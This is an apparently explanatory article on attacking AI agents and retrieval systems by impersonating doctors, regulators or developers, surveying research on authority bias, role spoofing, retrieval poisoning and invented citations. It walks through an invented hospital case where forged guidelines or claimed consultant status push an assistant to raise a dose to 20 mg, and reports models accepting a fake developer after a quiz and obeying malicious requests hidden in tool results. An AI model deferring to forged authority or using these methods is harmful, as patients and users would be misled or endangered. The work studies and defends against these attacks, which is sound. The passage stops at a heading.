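# Impersonating credentialed humans as an attack on AI agents and retrieval systems

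## What does it mean to impersonate an expert to an AI system?

Impersonating an expert to an AI system means giving it text that falsely appears to come from someone with a qualification, an office or permission, such as a doctor, a regulator or the system's own developer. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which continues the text it is given. The attacker may want the model to give a false answer, provide help it would otherwise refuse, or take some action through other software it controls. People have long posed as doctors and officials to other people, but a language model, unlike those earlier victims, usually has only the text to judge by.

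### One stream of text

Before a model processes anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the output of other programs all go into a single sequence, the context window. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes how the software separates these parts by starting each message with a special token followed by a word for the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool". Nobody can produce the special token by typing it, because the software turns a typed imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore reliably identify the source of any passage by finding the last genuine special token before it and reading the role that follows that token. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do this, because in ordinary conversations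 the style of a message indicates its sender almost as well.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is blunter. A language model only predicts the next token, so it can't keep commands and data strictly apart as a database can, and David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can learn to follow role markers but no outside mechanism forces it to.

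A language model on its own answers from its training and sometimes invents facts. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection first and then has the model answer from what it found. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that the retrieved passages may disagree, and that most of the 13 models tested favoured government bodies and newspapers over individuals as sources. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection so that the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

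An agent is a model that uses tools to act, for example to read mail, edit files or change records. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how a tool call works. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, its output is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation, which now contains both the user's request and whatever the tool fetched.

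Prompt injection exploits this arrangement by using text to get the model to do something its operator or user did not intend. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a car dealership's chatbot that someone tricked into selling a car for $1. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves instructions in something the system will read, and may have no access to the system itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the CV.

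Developers have responded by training models on an instruction hierarchy, under which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. OpenAI's version puts the company's own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that anyone above can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it.

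This gives only limited protection against impersonation. The hierarchy ranks instructions, so it doesn't apply to a false statement in a retrieved document. The role label, which the application sets, also identifies only the channel the text came through, not the person who wrote it. OpenAI describes the "user" role as covering end users' input and also as a catch-all for data supplied to the model.

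### Claims, credentials and identity

"She's a doctor", "she has a medical licence" and "that's her on the phone" are quite different claims for security purposes, though people can treat them as the same information in conversation.

An authority claim is any statement, true or false, that its author or source has expertise, office or permission. A credential is evidence of a qualification or office that others can check, such as a licence number in a register. An authenticated identity links the current user to one known individual through a procedure such as logging in with a staff card and PIN.

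A typed licence number is only a claim until someone looks it up. If the number is valid, a doctor with that number exists, but the person typing it may have copied it from a public register. Even a perfect login establishes only who someone is (authentication), not what they may do (authorisation). For example, a genuine cardiologist from another hospital may have no right to change orders on this ward.

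A model reading text receives only the claim of expertise. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation. A signature block or a scanned diploma is just more input from whoever is making the claim. Software outside the model can check the claim against a register or a login system and pass the result to the model.

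A model can correctly reject an unsupported claim of identity and then accept it on evidence that doesn't prove it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models, without evidence, that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model for a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a quiz, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. Abbas and Xu had prepared those answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and they never presented a credential.

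When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status allowed, both answered that it gave no extra access. The models had made an authentication error but not an authorisation error. Abbas and Xu see a danger that another program will copy "verified" into a stored record and later treat it as established. They report one outcome per model, which shows that the error happens but not how often.

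### An invented case: the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers staff questions about dosing from stored guidelines and can also amend medication orders. Suppose also that one drug has a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and an attacker wants the assistant to treat 20 mg as the maximum.

The attacker could start by lying to the assistant about who he is. He sits down at an unlocked ward terminal and types that he is the consultant on call, that the dose limit has gone up to 20 mg, and that a patient's order needs changing. This can change what the assistant believes (meaning only the answers it gives), what it agrees to help with, and what it does. It may start telling people that the limit is 20 mg. It might explain to a "consultant" how to override a dose alert, having refused to explain this to a visitor. It might also amend the order. One of these can change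 without the others. For example, the assistant might still give 10 mg as the limit but enter 20 mg because the "consultant" asked. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection, since the request arrives through the user's channel, where the assistant is supposed to take requests into account.

That scene involves two tendencies that experiments have to separate. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user asserts, whoever the user is. Authority bias is its tendency to accept a claim or obey an instruction because of who is said to back it.

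An attacker can also place the forgery in a document that the assistant retrieves. Suppose the attacker adds a false guideline to the document store under the name of the hospital's pharmacy committee. A week later, a nurse asks for the maximum dose and the assistant answers 20 mg. If she then asks it to raise the order to the permitted maximum, which she is fully entitled to do, it enters 20 mg. The assistant has acted on a false belief, although nobody lied to it in conversation and the document contained no instruction. A forged policy in the same store saying that ward staff may switch off dose alerts could likewise change what the assistant agrees to explain.

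Third, an attacker can impersonate an expert in material the agent reads while it works. For example, the assistant opens a transfer letter from another clinic, and the attacker has added an instruction, supposedly from the attending physician, to raise the order to 20 mg. This is indirect prompt injection, and the hierarchy should help because a letter has no authority to instruct the assistant. The attacker can try to get around that with role spoofing, which means writing the passage so that the model mistakes it for a message from the user or another privileged party. Or he can drop the instruction and present the claim that 20 mg is safe as the physician's opinion. He could also have the supposed physician vouch for the man at the terminal, which might make the assistant willing to help that man with more.

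OpenAI's *Model Spec* discusses a related case in which a user asks the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it also calls for turning off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this is a strange request from an IT department and ask the user about it. This is sensible advice when a request looks strange, but an impersonator's recommendation of a 20 mg dose may not.

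### Why defer to experts in the first place?

A dosing assistant should give a pharmacy committee more weight than an anonymous forum post, so having it ignore titles altogether would make it worse. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, explains in W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007) that nobody can be an expert in every field that affects them, so people expect to do better by following those who know more. He calls this the principle of authority. People also need a quick way to recognise an expert, and Cialdini says he looks at the diplomas on the wall of a doctor's waiting room. He describes a physical therapy ward where stroke patients were neglecting their exercises at home. After the therapists put up their degrees and certificates, compliance rose by 34 percent. The certificates were genuine, but the patients had no evidence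 of that beyond seeing them on the wall.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied only the name at the end. On an article about the feasibility of an atomic submarine, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others saw that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The main analysis covered 61 students and 244 readings. The share of readings that moved the student's opinion towards the article's position, minus the share that moved it away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The name had no detectable effect on how well students learned the facts; they got 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct, respectively.

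The effect varied by topic. On the submarine question, the figures were 36.0% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, while on the future of cinemas the distrusted source did slightly better. Four weeks later the two groups were nearly level, because agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. Hovland and Weiss also point out that they had no neutral condition, so they could not tell whether a good name adds persuasion or a bad one reduces it. A forger therefore cannot tell from this study whether an impressive title is worth inventing or whether it is enough to avoid a suspicious one.

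A 1966 hospital study by Hofling and colleagues, recounted by Rhoads and Cialdini in *The Business of Influence*, shows how little it takes to trigger deference. A stranger telephoned nurses, claimed to be a doctor and asked them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. The request broke four hospital rules, and 95% of the nurses were ready to comply. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* adds that only one nurse questioned who the caller was. Of those who went to give the drug, eleven had been aware of the dosage and ten had not noticed the problem. When 33 other nurses were asked what they would do, 31 said they would refuse. Compliance was lower in later studies that changed the request or used a drug the nurses knew better.

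The nurses were following a rule that usually works, because most people who ring a ward and say they are doctors are doctors. It fails when the caller is lying. The invented assistant is in much the same position, except that its caller can try again in writing as often as he likes, with almost no effort.

### Attack success rate and flip rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. If the attacker makes 50 attempts to get the order raised to 20 mg and 15 of them work, the rate is 15/50, or 30%. At that rate, if attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

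Flip rate has a different denominator, the number of questions a model first answered correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model then adopts a wrong answer proposed by the user. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 dosing questions right. A user claiming to be a pharmacist then proposes a wrong answer to each of those 80, and the assistant switches on 20, so the flip rate is 20/80, or 25%. Measuring how much the claimed title contributed requires the neutral condition that Hovland and Weiss lacked. If the same wrong answers from a user who mentions no profession flip 12 of the 80 (15%), the claim to be a pharmacist accounts for the other 10 percentage points, and the 15% is better attributed to sycophancy or plain inconsistency.

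Attack success rates also need a baseline. In one set of simulated office tasks, Edelman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of malicious requests when the real user made them, and 47.8% when the same requests arrived inside a tool result, disguised as a user's message. The forged messages were 96.2% as effective as genuine ones, so most of the model's apparent resistance was to the requests themselves and very little was to the forgery.

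## How far does an expert's name move a model's answer?

In experiments, attributing a wrong answer to an expert or a trusted source has changed between almost none and nearly nine in ten of the answers a model would otherwise have got right, depending on the model, the endorser's supposed standing and how the endorsement reaches the model. Most of these experiments resemble Hovland and Weiss's study of students but add a neutral condition.

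### Four ranks of endorser

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. They put each question to a model nine times, always in a fresh conversation. One version had no hint, and the other eight added a line after the question saying what kind of person thought a particular option was the answer, without giving reasons. Four of these lines named the right option and four named a wrong one. In the medical questions, the endorser was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

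Their clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that its developer trained on the larger model's output. Without a hint, it correctly answered 54.3% of the questions in MedQA, one of the medical datasets. With hints, its accuracy was as follows:

| Endorser | Right option endorsed | Wrong option endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
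| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A wrong endorsement lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 points when it came from a physician. With the physician's endorsement, the model got wrong at least about 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly (35.6/54.3), and more if the hint also corrected a few mistakes. Most of the drop occurred between the chief resident and the board-certified physician, although both are qualified doctors. The model may have responded to the phrase "board-certified" as much as to seniority.

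The top left figure is odd because accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost 8 or 9 points in this condition, and gained a point or two when the student endorsed a wrong answer. Perhaps these models treat a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer. That would also be a kind of authority bias, and an attacker could exploit it by attributing a true statement to someone with little expertise.

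Mammen and colleagues also measured confidence by the entropy of the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options and low when nearly all of it is on one. For the DeepSeek model on MedQA, a physician's wrong endorsement lowered average entropy by 0.261, while a first-year student's raised it by 0.131. These averages include questions the model still got right, but with the physician's endorsement more than four in five of its answers were wrong, so it had mostly become more confident in errors. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from Alibaba, instead became much less certain when a professor endorsed a wrong answer to an algebra problem.

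The ranking is also less tidy outside the medical example. On the algebra problems, a high-school student's wrong answer lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 20.9 points, and a professor's lowered it by 22.8. The model had started at only 27.6%, so its score could not fall much further. On the law exams, Gemma-3-12B's score fell more with a wrong answer from a third-year law student (25.4 points) than with one from a law clerk (21.5), though it fell most with one from a senior legal counsel (39.7).

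### Are reasoning models any safer?

Four of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. Mammen and colleagues conclude that these were about as susceptible as the others. Their experiment gives little support for this, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters instead of letting the model generate text, so the reasoning models apparently had no opportunity to reason.

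Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 27.7%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 99.3% when a physician endorsed the right option and 8.3% when a physician endorsed a wrong one, so it was practically copying the hint. But this isn't evidence that expertise overrides a model's knowledge, because a model that is guessing has no better answer to abandon.

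The no-hint baseline has a further problem. Qwen-2.5-14B, which is not a reasoning model, started at a respectable 52.3% on MedQA and gained 18.1 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Ruling out the endorsed option might help slightly, but hardly that much. More likely, the extra line changed how the model answered, for instance by making it readier to begin with an answer letter. Comparisons between ranks avoid this problem because every version with a hint has the extra line. When a physician endorsed the wrong answer, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 6.3 points below the baseline, which is 24.4 points lower than with the student.

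The models with good baselines give the fairest comparison. A physician's wrong endorsement cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning from 69.5% to 31.6%, and that of the non-reasoning Gemma-2-9B from 62.3% to 39.8%. Reasoning training clearly didn't protect the model when it had to answer at once. It is unknown whether it would have caught the error with time to work through the question.

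### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and let them write their answers out. Five of the models have public weights, and three are available only through their developers' services. In one condition, a short note before the question attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source". The note did not identify the source, and nobody had verified anything.

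| Model | Wrong without note | Wrong with note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of correct answers. These are large effects for a sentence anyone could type, and they are not limited to small or weak models. Grok-4.20 answered over 90% of the questions correctly without the note, but it flipped more often than any other model.

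Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers hardly changed. Kumar and Chopra interpret this as a real difference between models, since the same prompt worked on all the others. Their scoring software could interpret only about 77% of Gemini's responses, compared with more than 90% for every other model, so the result is a little less certain. Even so, it suggests that a capable model can resist a note like this. It is unknown why the note had so little effect on Gemini.

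A flip rate is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions a model gets right without the note, *f* its flip rate, and *r* the share of its original errors that the note happens to correct. With two possible answers, its accuracy with the note is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

A note endorsing a wrong answer should correct very few errors, so *r* is close to zero and the fall in accuracy is roughly *a* × *f*. For GPT-5.4, this gives 0.921 × 0.447, or 41.2 points, against a measured 41.5. For OLMo-3.1, it gives 0.468 × 0.829, or 38.8 points, against a measured 37.3. OLMo-3.1's flip rate is nearly twice GPT-5.4's, but it lost slightly less accuracy because it had fewer right answers to lose. Judged only by the fall in accuracy, OLMo-3.1 would seem more robust than GPT-5.4.

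The flip rates and error rates don't agree in every row. OLMo-2's flip rate implies a fall of about 68 points, but its reported error rates differ by only 48. The flip rates cover only questions where the software could read the answer in all three conditions (no note, a note endorsing the right answer and a note endorsing the wrong one), which may explain some of the mismatch.

Kumar and Chopra tried several wordings of the note on the five open models while keeping the wrong answer the same. A hedged remark that one source suggested the answer produced the fewest flips in every model, and the "verified source" produced the most. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers about 13% of the time after the hedged remark, 21% after a firmer statement and 66% or 67% after two versions that mentioned a verified source. This is good evidence that the note's wording affected the answers, though it can't entirely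 separate the effect of the source's authority from that of the sentence's certainty.

### The user as the expert

The same wrong answer was often much less persuasive when it came from the user than from a supposedly verified source. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified-source note with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert in the field and "pretty sure" of the answer. On 1,024 matched questions, the note raised Grok-4.20's error rate by 79.6 points, while the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the error rate by 34.5 points and the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For GPT-OSS and Gemma-4, the user's claim added 15 to 21 points and the note added nearly 80. The two had more similar effects on Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models, and again neither had much effect on Gemini.

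One plausible explanation is that developers have trained newer models to resist sycophancy without training them to doubt sources. But the comparison is not quite fair. "Verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", and the note came before the question, while the user's claim came after it. The experiment also had no user who gave the same wrong answer without claiming expertise, so it can't show how much the claimed expertise added.

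In a later test on three of the open models, Kumar and Chopra kept the quoted statement identical and changed only the description of the speaker, from a verified expert source to the user. The statement still had more influence when attributed to the source, by 20 to 50 points, and placing it before the question made little difference. The gap was 42% smaller in each of the three models than with the earlier, more natural wording, in which the user sounded less sure. That is strangely uniform given how much the models otherwise differ, so the measurement is worth repeating. The user in this version was also no longer an expert, so the gap combines the effect of being a source with the effect of expertise.

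Kumar and Chopra cite *When Truth Is Overridden*, in which Keyu Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated level of expertise had little effect, while putting the opinion in the first person rather than the third had more. This seems to conflict with the steep ranking in Mammen and colleagues' results, where the endorser was always a third person, but both findings could hold if models discount what users say about themselves and still give weight to a physician's reported opinion.

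By contrast, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) found that models gave in more often to vulnerable users, such as a medical student, than to users in positions of authority. Their preprint, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five leading models with nine user personas on 200 clinical scenarios, and the models gave in only 7.1% of the time overall. An attacker who poses as a senior consultant may sometimes do worse than one who poses as a nervous trainee.

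### When the user contradicts a document

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, seem to have found the reverse of Kumar and Chopra's result. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, using questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, they prepared two similar passages, one with the correct answer and one with a false answer substituted. They gave the model one passage as a document retrieved from a database and the other in the user's message, then swapped them.

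All six models made more errors when the false passage came from the user than when it came from the database. With the document placed first, ChatGPT-3.5 was wrong 11.6% of the time when the user supplied the false passage and 5.4% when the database did. The figures were 19.8% and 2.5% for Mistral, and 32.8% and 9.7% for Vicuna. For the newer Llama3-8B, they were 21.5% and 6.1% on the hardest type of substitution.

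Even when the user's passage was false, the models gave the correct answer at least two-thirds of the time, so "trust humans more" is a slightly misleading description of the result. The models did not generally side with the user, but a false passage misled them more often when it came from the user. Li and colleagues say the order of the passages isn't a significant factor, but Vicuna's gap almost disappeared when the user's passage came first (20.1% against 18.6%). The other models kept a clear gap in both orders.

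The two sets of findings can both be true because the experiments gave the user and the source different kinds of support. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the document's only endorsement was that it came from a database, while the user supplied a paragraph of evidence and told the model to read it before answering. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, the source was labeled "verified" and the user offered only an opinion. Li and colleagues also tested older models and had the user and the source contradict each other in one prompt, whereas Kumar and Chopra set each against the model's own knowledge in separate conversations.

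No one in Li and colleagues' prompts has a title or credential, so what they call authority bias is closer to sycophancy, or to following the user's instruction to read the passage. The comparison suggests that a forged text isn't particularly persuasive just because it arrives through retrieval, and that its label matters more. Kumar and Chopra have some direct evidence for this. When they moved their verified-source statement from a note into a block marked as a retrieved document, Qwen3.5's error rate dropped from 84.9% to 41.0% and GPT-OSS's from 98.4% to 70.3%. The statement still had a strong effect, but a good part of its original effect had depended on its placement.

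Neither team tested the case that matters most for the invented hospital assistant, where a user who claims to be the consultant on call contradicts a guideline marked as the pharmacy committee's. Present evidence doesn't show which one the assistant would follow.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that checks the claims in each passage regardless of who made them. Their system, Conflict Detection Enhanced Query, first has a language model find pairs of contradictory sentences in the two passages. It then breaks those sentences into single claims, scores each one using a web search, and tells the answering model which passage scored higher. On Llama3-8B, this cut the gap between user-caused and database-caused errors from 15.4 points to 5.3 on the hardest substitutions.

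Simpler fixes did not work as well. Fine-tuning a model on about 900 examples helped only with the more obvious falsehoods. When five models were asked to decide for themselves which passage was more credible, and were given the source of each one, they chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time. They answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly when given only the true passage, so the difficulty was in judging credibility, not in reading.

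Li and colleagues report that the whole process, including the web search, takes about 4.3 seconds per question, compared with under 0.4 seconds for generating an answer alone. A more serious limitation is that their questions came from Wikipedia, so a search could easily find the truth. A hospital's own dosing policy may not appear anywhere on the public web, and an attacker who can plant a document in the hospital's files may also be able to plant a few web pages to support it.

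### Medical advice

Much of this research is in medicine. Geduk and colleagues tested five commercial chatbots on 200 diagnostic cases in dental and jaw radiology, half with images and half described in text. They wrote the cases in Turkish and asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. They gave each chatbot every case in three separate sessions. The first session used a neutral prompt, the second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist.

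Pooled accuracy was 58.8% in the neutral sessions, 47.8% with the unattributed suggestion and 35.5% with the radiologist's supposed opinion. All five chatbots did worst in the last condition. Gemini 3 had the highest neutral score, but its accuracy halved, from 65.0% to 32.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest drop, from 59.5% to 44.0%.

Geduk and colleagues report that the five chatbots adopted the suggested diagnosis in an average of 21% of cases when it had no author and 43% when it came from the radiologist, about twice as often. The odds of adoption, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, rose from 0.27 to 0.75, a ratio of about 2.8. After statistical adjustment, the ratio was 2.92.

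The flip rates followed the same pattern, rising from 25.8% to 52.1% for ChatGPT-5.3 and from 14.3% to 33.4% for Grok 4. The difference is a reasonable estimate of what the radiologist's name added, although the attributed sentence is also worded more definitely ("has stated" rather than "is thought"). A fairer control would have had an unnamed person state the diagnosis just as firmly.

When asked to rate their certainty from 0 to 100, the chatbots averaged 89.6 in the neutral sessions and 76.7 with the radiologist's endorsement, a much smaller drop than in accuracy. With the endorsement, their ratings were also no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a doctor could not have used them to spot the wrong answers.

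Geduk and colleagues recorded one response per condition. They also left the chatbots' reasoning modes off, so their study doesn't settle the question about reasoning models either. They deliberately chose wrong diagnoses that a clinician might consider, which makes the test realistic, but the effect would probably be smaller for a plainly absurd suggestion.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) report a similar ranking for medical questions in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. According to Kumar and Chopra's summary, accuracy fell further as the endorser's professional authority rose. Two of the three researchers also worked on *Who Endorsed It?*, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

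A much larger study found a much smaller effect. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) described inserting fabricated medical claims into hospital discharge notes, simulated clinical cases and social media posts. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that they tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the medical school behind the study, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. Models accepted 31.7% of the false claims when the wording was neutral, according to Geduk and colleagues, and 34.6% when the text added that an expert vouched for the claim, according to Medical Brief.

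So citing an expert raised acceptance by 2.9 points, and the models would have accepted most of those claims anyway. Any increase is still notable. Omar and colleagues tried ten kinds of fallacious argument, and most made models more sceptical, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. An appeal to popularity, for example, tended to reduce acceptance. Only the appeal to authority and the slippery slope (the argument that one step will lead to disaster) increased it.

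The effect is 2.9 points here and 22 in the radiology study partly because the two studies measure different things. Omar and colleagues tested whether models would accept a fabricated claim, while Geduk and colleagues asked for a difficult diagnosis with a tempting alternative. An unnamed "expert" is also vaguer than a specialist in the relevant field. A model has more reason to change its answer when that answer is uncertain and the prompt cites the right kind of specialist.

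The kind of document may matter more than an explicit appeal to expertise. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. A discharge note already looks like a doctor's work, so it doesn't need an expert's endorsement. To exploit this, an attacker would need to know what such notes look like, but wouldn't need to invent a distinguished doctor.

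### When the expert is right

All these falls in accuracy come from experiments in which the endorser was wrong. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MedQA rose from 54.3% to 92.4%, slightly more than it fell when the physician was wrong. Phi-4-Reasoning gained 28.6 points and Gemma-2-9B 27.3. Authority bias, which Mammen and colleagues describe as a vulnerability, would improve most answers in a hospital where physicians are usually right.

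The radiology study had no condition in which the endorsed answer was correct. Its chatbots were right only 58.8% of the time unaided. Real radiologists would presumably do better on ordinary cases, so a chatbot that deferred to them might well become more accurate.

How much a model should defer to a claimed expert depends on how often such claims are genuine. Suppose the hospital assistant must choose between two dose limits and, from its own evidence, gives 10 mg a probability of 80% and 20 mg a probability of 20%. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time then says the limit is 20 mg. A pharmacist is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so the odds in favour of 20 mg rise from 0.25 to 2.25. This is a probability of 69%, so the assistant should change its answer.

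Now suppose that one in five such "pharmacists" is an impostor who always endorses the wrong limit. If 20 mg is correct, the chance of hearing it endorsed is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.28. The endorsement now multiplies the odds by only about 2.6, which brings the probability of 20 mg to 39%, so the assistant should keep its original answer. The message is identical in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from the text which one it is in.

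## Do invented citations and reputable-sounding sources make a claim more believable?

When two claims conflict and a model has little other information, it tends to favour the one with the more official-sounding source. Invented academic citations have less predictable effects. In the largest experiment so far, they led some models to accept more false claims and others to accept fewer, and they made every model less accurate on true claims.

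### Real and invented citations

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, collected 110,282 short true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached real and invented citations, each giving an author, a publication and a year, to produce 220,564 prompts, about 55,000 for each combination of true or false claim and real or invented citation. The models also received the claims with no citation. They call the test AuthorityBench, but it is different from *AuthorityBench* by Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), which tests whether models can tell how authoritative a source is.

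Three small models answered all the prompts, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the truth label for each claim and marked whether each answer was a hallucination, roughly meaning that it contained false or made-up content. The table gives the share of answers it marked as hallucinations.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | Reported rise (points) | False claim, no citation |
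|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.3 | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.8 | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.7 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 | 19.4% |

For Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the reported rise is smaller than the difference between the columns by up to one point, probably because Khurana and colleagues calculated the rise from the full dataset's baseline.

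Khurana and colleagues conclude that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but in their own baselines two of the seven, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2, did worse on false claims with no citation. Adding invented citations to true claims still clearly worsened results, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini the rise was 15.6 points, so most of the added errors came from having any citation at all rather than from the citation being invented. But a citation counted as "real" if the publication merely existed. Half of all citations came from a different field than the claim, so a correct medical fact might be paired with a genuine court case.

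On false claims, invented citations cut Llama's errors by 13.9 points and Claude's by 6.5, and GPT 5.4 mini also made fewer errors. Errors rose by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4, and hardly changed in DeepSeek. On average across true and false claims, citations made every model less accurate, but Llama's average combines a large rise in errors on true claims with a large fall on false ones.

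### Suspicion or deference?

Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as a failure to reason properly "under authority pressure". This is puzzling because the citation in these prompts supports the claim, so a model that simply deferred to the cited author would accept the true claim and be right more often. If the extra errors are denials, the models are going against the cited author rather than deferring.

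The citations seem to have made Llama, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini more sceptical. Their error rates rose on true claims and fell by roughly the same amount on false ones, as would happen if a citation made a model that answers only "true" or "false" more likely to reject any claim. The Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim. Greater scepticism doesn't explain this, because it would have reduced their errors on false claims, and neither does greater credulity, which would have reduced their errors on true ones.

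A model might deny a true claim, accept it and then invent details of the supposed study, or decline to confirm it because the reference looks wrong. The yes-or-no marking doesn't separate these cases, so it can't settle the question. Khurana and colleagues describe the result as models denying correct facts, but they don't show how many of the errors were denials.

Some evidence suggests that models react to citations that look out of place. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7.0% with citations from law and 35.7% with citations from other fields. But Claude's error rate was almost the same whether or not the citations came from the claim's field, so a mismatch alone can't explain the errors.

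The most dramatic figures come from general knowledge, where invented citations on true claims produced error rates of 77.9% for Llama, 77.4% for Claude and 68.9% for GPT 5.4 mini. But comparing real with invented citations means little in this field, because none of the "real" citations matched their claims. The claims came from Wikipedia, which has no structured academic citations to draw on, so Khurana and colleagues used authors, publications and years from the other three fields. An academic reference is also out of place on a fact about a pop group, and a model might reasonably treat it as a sign that something is wrong.

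If suspicion is the right explanation for some models, supporting a false claim with a reference could make them less likely to believe it. A forger might do better by attaching a dubious reference to a true claim. In the invented hospital, he could cite a nonexistent paper for the correct 10 mg limit and hope that the assistant rejects the limit.

### An earlier test with only false claims

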